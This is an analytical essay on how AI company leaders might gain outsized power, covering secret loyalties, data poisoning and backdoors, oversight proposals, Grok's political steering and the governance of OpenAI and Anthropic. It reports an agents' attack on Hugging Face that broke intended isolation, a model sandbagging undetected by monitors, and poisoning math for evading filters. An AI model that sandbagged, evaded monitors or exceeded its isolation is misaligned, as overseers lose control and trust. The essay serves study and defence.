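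To pull further away, the leader must speed up again before the rival catches up, or stop the rival from following. Forethought suggests that the leader could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. Rising costs could help too, since only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. A chief executive who wanted a decisive lead would therefore probably need more than clever AI researchers. Buying chips and lobbying are easier to notice than research, but sabotage might not be.

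So far the companies report that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research still depends on people. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, so the company looked for signs of this acceleration in Mythos Preview. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

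In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern". It can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Anthropic claims that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research in August, also under human supervision. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He may be right that the process has begun, but it isn't yet self-sustaining, because it stops whenever people step away.

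Epoch's scores fit that reading. The best public score rose at a rate of 14.7 points a year between 7 August and 11 December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from then until 9 June 2026. A powerful feedback loop should have produced a clear acceleration. But each score has a margin of error of about three points, so these figures could miss a moderate acceleration, and they don't include progress that a company has kept to itself.

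### What outsiders can't see

Companies largely decide what outsiders learn about their internal models. Fortune (2026) reported that a second unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since deactivated the model and has never publicly named it. Outsiders know of it only because of the attack, which OpenAI itself took about a week to discover. When Forethought published its paper in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

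A model could also help to hide its own abilities. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform and avoid detection, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nobody has found Astra doing this for a plotter, but the experiment makes a disappointing test result weaker evidence than it used to be that insiders have only a small lead.

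Safety delays also prolong exclusive access for any staff who keep using the model. A leader who wanted that access could give the same reason for a delay as one who sincerely feared misuse. Looking at what staff can do during the delay helps distinguish these motives, since a pause that also restricts researchers and executives gives them much less of an advantage than one that only keeps customers waiting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, which it says came at great cost and delayed its own research.

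Companies usually have a financial reason to release models quickly. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argues that companies recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Delay is therefore expensive. But the pressure is weaker when a company releases a model and blocks only a few dangerous abilities, because it can still sell the rest. The blocked abilities may be the ones that would most help someone seize power.

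Forethought suggests that when a company withholds a model from the public, it could avoid leaving the model to a few insiders by giving auditors, regulators, its board and legislators from several parties the same access as its executives, or at least letting them see records of how the executives use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and let its partners use it to repair their software. Testers can find out what a model can do, but they would need the usage records to know what the company's leaders are doing with it.

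## Checking who can change what a model does

A head start gives a company leader a strong model, but most of the routes to power also require someone to make that model favour him over its users. An assessor can check each point where a company shapes its models and ask who makes the decision, what trace it leaves and whether anyone outside the company could notice.

### Six points of control

A model first learns from its training data, an enormous collection of text and code. In post-training, the company gives it a personality and teaches it what to refuse, guided by the model specification, a document on how the model should behave. Once the model is running, the company can still change its answers through the system prompt, instructions that the model reads before every conversation. The company also sets a usage policy for what customers may do with the model, and chooses its customers.

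Arrangements differ between companies, but they typically look like this:

| Point of control | Who normally decides | What record it leaves | Who outside could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data and pre-training engineers | Datasets, filters and logs, if the company keeps them | Hardly anyone |
| Post-training | A smaller group of researchers | Training examples, code and saved copies of the model | Customers and testers, but only through the model's answers |
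| Model specification | Research and policy staff, with senior approval | Successive versions of the document | Anyone, if the company publishes it |
| System prompt | Product staff | A short text and its edit history | Users who compare answers over time |
| Usage policy | Legal and policy staff | The public policy and any private exceptions | Anyone for the policy, almost nobody for the exceptions |
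| Choice of customers | Sales staff, or executives for sensitive deals | Contracts and access lists | Customers whom the company turns away |

The chief executive can usually overrule all of these people. Outsiders know little about who approves what in practice. Davidson told AXRP that post-training staff were probably best placed to insert a loyalty into a model, but added that he didn't know how the companies organise their teams.

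Even people outside a company can tamper with its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get past the model's safety rules. Anthropic researchers found that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

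Filters help less than one might expect. Those 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. If a filter removes a share p of the poisoned text, an attacker has to plant 287,000/(1 − p) tokens for 287,000 to get through. If the filter catches 99.9%, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens, which is still less than 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This assumes that 250 documents would also be enough to poison a much larger model.

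A backdoor is much simpler than a loyalty, though. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone could create a sophisticated loyalty through the first stage of training, because it probably requires the more precise changes that post-training allows. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs to be an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that get past them. They also suspect that companies vet this data less carefully. An assessor with limited time should start with post-training.

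A leader could instead write the favouritism into the model specification. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with such open loyalties. These checks work only if the company publishes the specification it actually uses. Customers can currently read a specification but can't verify that the company trained the model on it. Banerjee and Aarne want a security standard that would let companies prove that they did.

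Choosing customers also gives a company power over other countries' politics. Filan suggested to Davidson that a company could refuse to sell to governments that seem likely to stage a coup. Davidson thought it might instead sell them models that won't help with a coup, but he expected this to be complicated, because building a surveillance state involves many narrow tasks that look harmless on their own. A company's leader could also give an ally a model without the usual restrictions, and the public might never learn of the contract.

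### Grok's changing politics

The best-documented case of a company steering a model's politics is Grok, the chatbot that xAI offers on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered that a new system prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who, it said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

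On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a dog or a baseball player. A New York Times reporter documented it the same day. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that this person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

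Musk also demanded changes publicly. In June, after a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk accused Grok of parroting the legacy media and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok now associated the left with more violent incidents. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

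xAI's control over Grok was crude. In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices for the audience on X.

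Publishing the prompts didn't expose everything that shaped Grok's answers. Tests in April had found that Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. When someone asked for more transparency about such methods, an xAI engineer replied only "Good point". A newer version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions. AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that users found this too, and that xAI appears to have stopped it by editing the published prompt.

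The February edit might have counted as a secret loyalty until users found it, but Grok's slant was visible in its answers to ordinary questions. Banerjee and Aarne consider such bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because testers can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. Grok showed no sign of being the kind of model they worry about most, which hides its purpose, adapts to avoid detection and works towards its owner's goals in many different situations.

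Davidson called Musk's steering of Grok shameless and thought it natural for someone who wants more influence and controls an influential AI system. He expects other leaders to steer their models a little too, but he isn't sure that any of them would go as far as giving a model a secret loyalty. Grok is better evidence for mild steering than for secret loyalties. It shows that a company can change a popular product's politics within days, and that its review process may not stop an unauthorised edit. But users repeatedly caught the changes, so the case doesn't show that a company can keep them hidden.

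### Why secrecy is the hard part

A leader who fears that a better test will expose his secretly loyal model could lock away or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but his colleagues might ask why. If the company has released the weights for anyone to download, he can't get them back.

He would also have to find every copy of the incriminating training data and code, and remove them without leaving a suspicious gap. Some employees can examine the model with better tools than outsiders have, and customers will try it in situations the company never thought of. Davidson thinks AI might be well on its way to superintelligence before a company could be confident of avoiding detection, though he expects a superintelligent system to find a way to do so eventually.

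The risk of discovery deters a leader only if the tests are good enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testing detected little of a secret loyalty, while inspecting the training data did better. A plotter is therefore more likely to be caught by someone inspecting an old dataset than by a customer questioning the model. But inspecting the data may also fail. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

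Banerjee is more hopeful about detection because a secret loyalty must have a beneficiary. He counts roughly 25 high-priority suspects, such as company leaders and senior officials of powerful states, or 500 to 2,000 people if one includes every technical insider. Testers could put the model in realistic situations where it could help each suspect. The plotter may also want to check that the loyalty works, which requires some way of detecting it, and Banerjee says it is possible that defenders might discover the same method. If testers catch the plotter once, the company can exclude him and train a new model, whereas bad goals that develop by accident may reappear in the next training run.

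### Making tampering harder to hide

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to make training data hard to alter unnoticed. Companies would keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, log every change and record where each piece came from. They would also save copies of the model during training and give each one a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If someone secretly swapped the finished model for another, the fingerprints would not match.

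Fingerprints can't show that the original model was honest. They are also hard to use during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Repeating the training run isn't a reliable check either, since two runs with the same data usually produce slightly different models. Saving everything that happened at each step would help, but Banerjee and Aarne admit that it would take an impractical amount of storage.

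The second defence is to divide the work. At least two people would have to approve any change to a dataset or the release of a new model, and different teams would handle different stages of filtering. Davidson would also stop the staff who shape a model from seeing the code used to test it, because anyone who can read the tests can train the model to pass them. But dividing the work slows research, and Banerjee and Aarne note that it gives more power to the few people who understand the whole filtering system.

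Logging what employees ask internal models to do may be easier. Banerjee expects a plotter to use automated AI researchers for the technical work, as Kastner's chief executive does. The plotter would have to tell them what he wants in fairly plain language, so a reviewer could look for suspicious requests without understanding everything they do afterwards. The log would have to cover executives, and they must not be able to edit it.

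Someone also has to notice the warning signs in time. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research and found that hundreds of agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. If a company can miss this much activity, it could easily miss a few unusual training jobs that an executive has approved. Hugging Face was able to raise the alarm about the attack, but a secret loyalty might harm nobody for years, leaving no victim to report it. Still, the investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done, so records can be valuable even if nobody reads them at the time.

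Companies could also restrict helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests. Banerjee worries about senior leaders partly because they have access to these models and can bypass monitoring. Some researchers need helpful-only models for safety tests, so a ban would be impractical. A company could instead require a second person to approve each use, keep full records and give the chief executive no standing access.

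Rivals could also check one another's models. Banerjee suggests that a worried government have models from several companies work on the same problem and compare the results. Anthropic and OpenAI set a modest precedent in June and July 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's leading public models (Anthropic, 2025). But a check for secret loyalties would have to cover internal models as well. Banerjee also thinks that one company will more likely than not pull ahead, which would leave nobody able to check the most dangerous model.

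Government testers have a good reason to look for models that favour their makers. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that US agencies have no similar reason to look for models that favour the executive branch, which they are part of, and that their test results are classified. Their testing is therefore a better safeguard against a disloyal chief executive of an AI company than against an ambitious president.

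The chief executive is the hardest insider to restrain. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* asks companies to adopt "zero-trust" controls on training, which require everyone, including executives, to justify their access. But a rule that two engineers must approve a change gives little protection if the chief executive can dismiss them both.

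### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who works inside the company might be harder to intimidate. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with nearly the same access as its staff. Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI.

By early October, the arrangements were still mostly plans. Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said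 it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks.

Nobody has settled whom the evaluators will answer to. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. The source of the money matters because an evaluator is a weak check on a chief executive if it reports only to him and he can end its contract. A stronger arrangement would let the evaluator report directly to the board and to someone outside the company.

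The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, but this could discourage staff from speaking freely to them.

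By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, will need Anthropic's permission to publish if Anthropic counts it as a new firm. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major cuts. If they disclose such cuts, readers will know that something is missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or evidence against an executive.

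Earlier reviews show what evaluators can get when a company cooperates. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal evidence about Claude Opus 4 and an unredacted draft of an internal review of the company's sabotage risk report (METR, 2025). However, METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of important assumptions. Later, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' step-by-step reasoning. It wrote each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it released. In that project, METR examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, but not what the company's leaders were doing with the agents.

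Better access also won't make the tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings of a test. Evaluators who wanted to rule out a secret loyalty would therefore need the training records and saved copies of the model as well as the finished model. Access "comparable to an employee's" may not include the records of how executives use internal models, since few employees can read the chief executive's logs.

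## Finding out who can remove the chief executive

An embedded evaluator who finds evidence against a chief executive has to take it to someone who can dismiss him. Dismissal works best early, because it ends his authority over staff and his access to the company's systems, but a model he has already made secretly loyal would keep favouring him. Kastner's fictional chief executive does the decisive work in his first two months, so a board that dismissed him in the third would be too late.

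Four questions about a company's governing documents help an assessor find out who has this power:

1. Who elects the directors?
2. Who can dismiss the chief executive?
3. Who can change the rules?
4. Who can enforce the company's public purpose, if it has one?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive, as Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The formal power to remove the chief executive therefore nearly always belongs to the board. Knowing who appoints the directors tells an assessor more, because directors who owe their seats to the chief executive are unlikely to vote for removal. It also matters who can change the rules, because someone with enough votes can repeal a safeguard.

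The certificate of incorporation lists the classes of shares and their votes. A listed company's prospectus and annual proxy statement show who holds the shares. Trust agreements and promises to regulators are often in separate documents, so an assessor who reads only the certificate may miss the most important limits. It also helps to count the people who hold the votes, because a 51 per cent majority may be spread among a million savers or held by one man.

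### Five companies compared

In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios named SpaceX as the owner of xAI, which makes Grok, so SpaceX's shareholders now indirectly own xAI.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the rules | Who can enforce a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The company's board, which shares most of its members with the foundation's | The board and shareholders, after notice to two attorneys general for major changes | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, and larger shareholders |
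| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' special share decides the other three | The board | The board and the founders for most matters, with special rules for the trust | Shareholders with enough stock |
| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | The board, with Page and Brin's agreement | Nobody, because it has no such legal purpose |
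| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The board, with Zuckerberg's agreement | Nobody, for the same reason |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk's votes weighing most | The board, although Musk's votes protect him | The board and shareholders, again with Musk's votes weighing most | Nobody, for the same reason |

Zuckerberg and Musk owe their position to supervoting shares, which give them a far larger share of the votes than of the company's capital. The figure for Zuckerberg comes from *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could vote them out and return, so in practice nobody inside the company can remove him against his will.

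Alphabet is different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doesn't control the shareholder votes. Page and Brin, who founded Google, together held slightly more than half of them in 2025, so they could replace the board and then Pichai. Their control makes Pichai easier to remove than Zuckerberg, but it also means an assessor should count them among the company's leaders, although neither is chief executive.

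OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors for failing to do so if the shareholders suing together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million worth was about 24,100 shares. Customers and citizens can't sue on this ground, even if the company's conduct affects them. Courts also give directors wide latitude in balancing these interests.

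A company can drop its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI began as one in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024, but the public didn't learn this until CNBC reported it in August 2025. An assessor has to check the current certificate because a company's founding announcement may no longer be true.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business at the time, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Altman had helped design this arrangement, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Any four of the board's six members could dismiss him. The members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

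On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever told him in a video call, and the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, learned of the decision just before the public did.

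On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Employees wanted to know what he had done, but the directors wouldn't give details. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with financial wrongdoing or safety failures, which made the board's silence harder to defend.

Altman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed. Murati had sided with him, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. That weekend the directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined. Late on Sunday night, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

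By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Many employees believed in Altman, but they also held valuable equity, as Time points out, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

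Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Time counts only three directors as having fired Altman, but Sutskever also voted to fire him. Microsoft later got a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in 2024. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

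The directors could legally have held out, since no court had overturned their decision and Microsoft had no vote to overrule it. But the staff could have quit and left them in charge of an almost empty company, and Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its models. The board's power to dismiss Altman depended on enough people being willing to work for his successor.

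The directors also made their weak position worse. They had no lasting successor ready, hadn't prepared their largest investor, and didn't give employees a reason to support them. A board that could show staff its evidence might do much better. Employees who thought their chief executive was plotting to seize a country would presumably also be less eager to follow him to another company. The episode is therefore good evidence that a popular chief executive can survive being dismissed for a lack of candour, but much weaker evidence that he could survive being dismissed for plotting a coup.

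Automation might change the balance of power again. In 2023, Altman's supporters could have left OpenAI and taken most of its expertise with them. If AI systems did most of the research, a board could lose hundreds of people and still have a working company. That would help the board only if those systems obeyed the company. If they were secretly loyal to the chief executive, the company would still depend on a workforce loyal to him after the board dismissed him.

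### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. Later funding rounds have reduced these percentages, but whatever its share, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Altman received no shares in the conversion, so unlike Zuckerberg, he had no votes of his own to protect him.

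Formally, OpenAI has two ways to remove Altman. The company's board can dismiss him, and if it refuses, the foundation can appoint directors who will. But when the conversion took effect, the two boards were almost identical. Altman sat on both, and the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee. If the company's board had refused to dismiss Altman, the decision to overrule it would have fallen to nearly the same people.

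The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have challenged the conversion. OpenAI made several promises in return for their consent:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' returns.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation and can demand safeguards or stop the release of a model.
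- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These promises give two outside officials a way to hold OpenAI to its purpose that the old board never had. They are less useful against a chief executive who wants exclusive access, because the company may still use a model internally after its release is stopped. Kolter's seat matters more in that case, because he can hear what executives tell the company's board and does not depend on them for a place on it.

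The promises may not last. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes OpenAI as Wall Street's next major AI listing. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure depressed its share price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The attorneys general could refuse, and an assessor could learn a lot about the strength of this check from their decision.

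### Anthropic's two special shares

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told them it couldn't. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 does let a board majority dismiss Dario Amodei, though it also gives his fellow founders unusual power.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price, counting shares that employees and others may still receive. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Control rests largely on two shares that carry no right to profits.

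#### The founders' share

Founder LLC holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express, so four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes.

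The founders also have ordinary votes. After the listing, each held about 3.2% of the Class A shares, which together have 49.9% of the vote. Each founder's holding is therefore worth 0.032 × 49.9, or about 1.6% of the total vote, which matches the figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they have 50.1 + (7 × 1.6), or 61.3%. If they split four to three, the four have 56.5%, and the other three can't defeat them even with the support of every public shareholder.

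As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. Three of five would be enough, and so would two of three. The share lapses only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two people could therefore direct a majority of the general votes in one of the world's most valuable companies. If the founders can't reach a majority, the LLC must cast the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a three-three split among six founders would leave the decision to the other shareholders.

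This power doesn't depend on the founders' wealth. They own about 10% of the company, have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away nearly all of it without losing the Class F vote. Issuing new shares can't dilute that vote either. Zuckerberg, by contrast, loses votes if he sells enough of his supervoting shares.

#### The trust's share

The founders can't choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Class F share normally carries the right to fill the other three seats. Trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic. At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The trustees were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the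 former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. But it can appoint four directors who will. If the trustees and directors each decide by simple majority, three trustees could replace the four directors the trust appoints, and the replacements could outvote the other three directors. The founders' 50.1% gives them no say in either vote.

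The trustees would first need to know that something was wrong. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They depend on directors, executives and perhaps evaluators for information. A board committee on safety and risk might help. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

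Anthropic also gives an executive a say in the search for directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. She is the company's president, chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The trust can still elect whomever it likes.

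#### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust's power has always been limited. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, explained that a supermajority of shareholders could check the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. In June 2026 Fortune called this a "kill switch" because enough investors could end the trust.

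The prospectus appears to have moved that check closer to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no right to profits and carry votes only on certain protected matters. Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the press accounts give the percentage of employees that the founders would need, so an assessor has to look for four details in the certificate and the trust agreement:

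- which of the trust's powers the vote can change
- how large a majority of Class E it requires
- whether the board must propose the change first
- whether employees vote in secret.

The third detail could decide a fight over the chief executive. Suppose the trust's directors dismiss Amodei, and four founders and most employees want him back. If only the board can propose a change to the trust's power, those directors can block it. If the founders and employees can act without the board, they could strip the trust of its power and reinstate him.

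OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023 and had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman reinstated. Anthropic's staff would have a formal way to get the same result. They could equally use their votes to protect the trust, since the founders can't overrule the trust without them. But an employee whose manager can see his vote, or whose wealth depends on the share price, may find it hard to oppose a popular chief executive.

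When the Class F share lapses, the board would divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, but thinks its members make it look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If so, the trust might notice misuse of company money sooner than it would notice a suspicious training run.

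### Should founders have this much control?

The argument for founder control is that it protects a chief executive who puts safety ahead of investors' financial demands. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70 billion of that falls due within a year. Investors who worry about those bills may want it to release a profitable model before it has finished testing. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If ordinary shareholders had the votes at a company, they could replace a chief executive who kept such a promise.

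The founders' voting control also stops a hostile buyer. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Someone who bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. This protection is useful if the buyer might be someone plotting to seize power or a foreign government that wants a frontier model. It matters less while the company is so expensive. At the listing price, half of the existing shares would have cost about $550 billion, which few buyers could raise.

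Supporters can also point to investors' returns. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the most promising companies may find it easier to demand extra votes, so the comparison doesn't prove that founder control caused the difference. It also measures only shareholders' returns, which might be high even if a company's leader gained control of a country.

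The case against founder control is that the votes that protect a founder from impatient investors also protect him from people with better reasons to remove him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives Meta as an example. Meta resisted shareholder activists who spent years trying to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. The activists may not have had the right remedy, but Zuckerberg's votes let him resist them whether or not other shareholders agreed with them.

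Anthropic's version is safer than Meta's in one respect, because seven people share the votes. A founder who wanted to plot alone would have to hide it from six colleagues, several of whom are well placed to understand the evidence. Kaplan is chief science officer, and Olah leads research into how models work internally. Amodei's colleagues couldn't dismiss him themselves, because that takes four of the seven directors, but the trust's directors would probably take a warning from them seriously.

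The same fact looks worse if several founders act together. An insider group usually has access and expertise but can't control the company's formal decisions. Four founders together would have that control too. The seven founders also know one another extremely well. Most were working together before they left OpenAI, two are siblings, and all seven have stayed united since they founded Anthropic. Their unity may reflect good judgement, but it gives outsiders little evidence that any of them would vote against the others.

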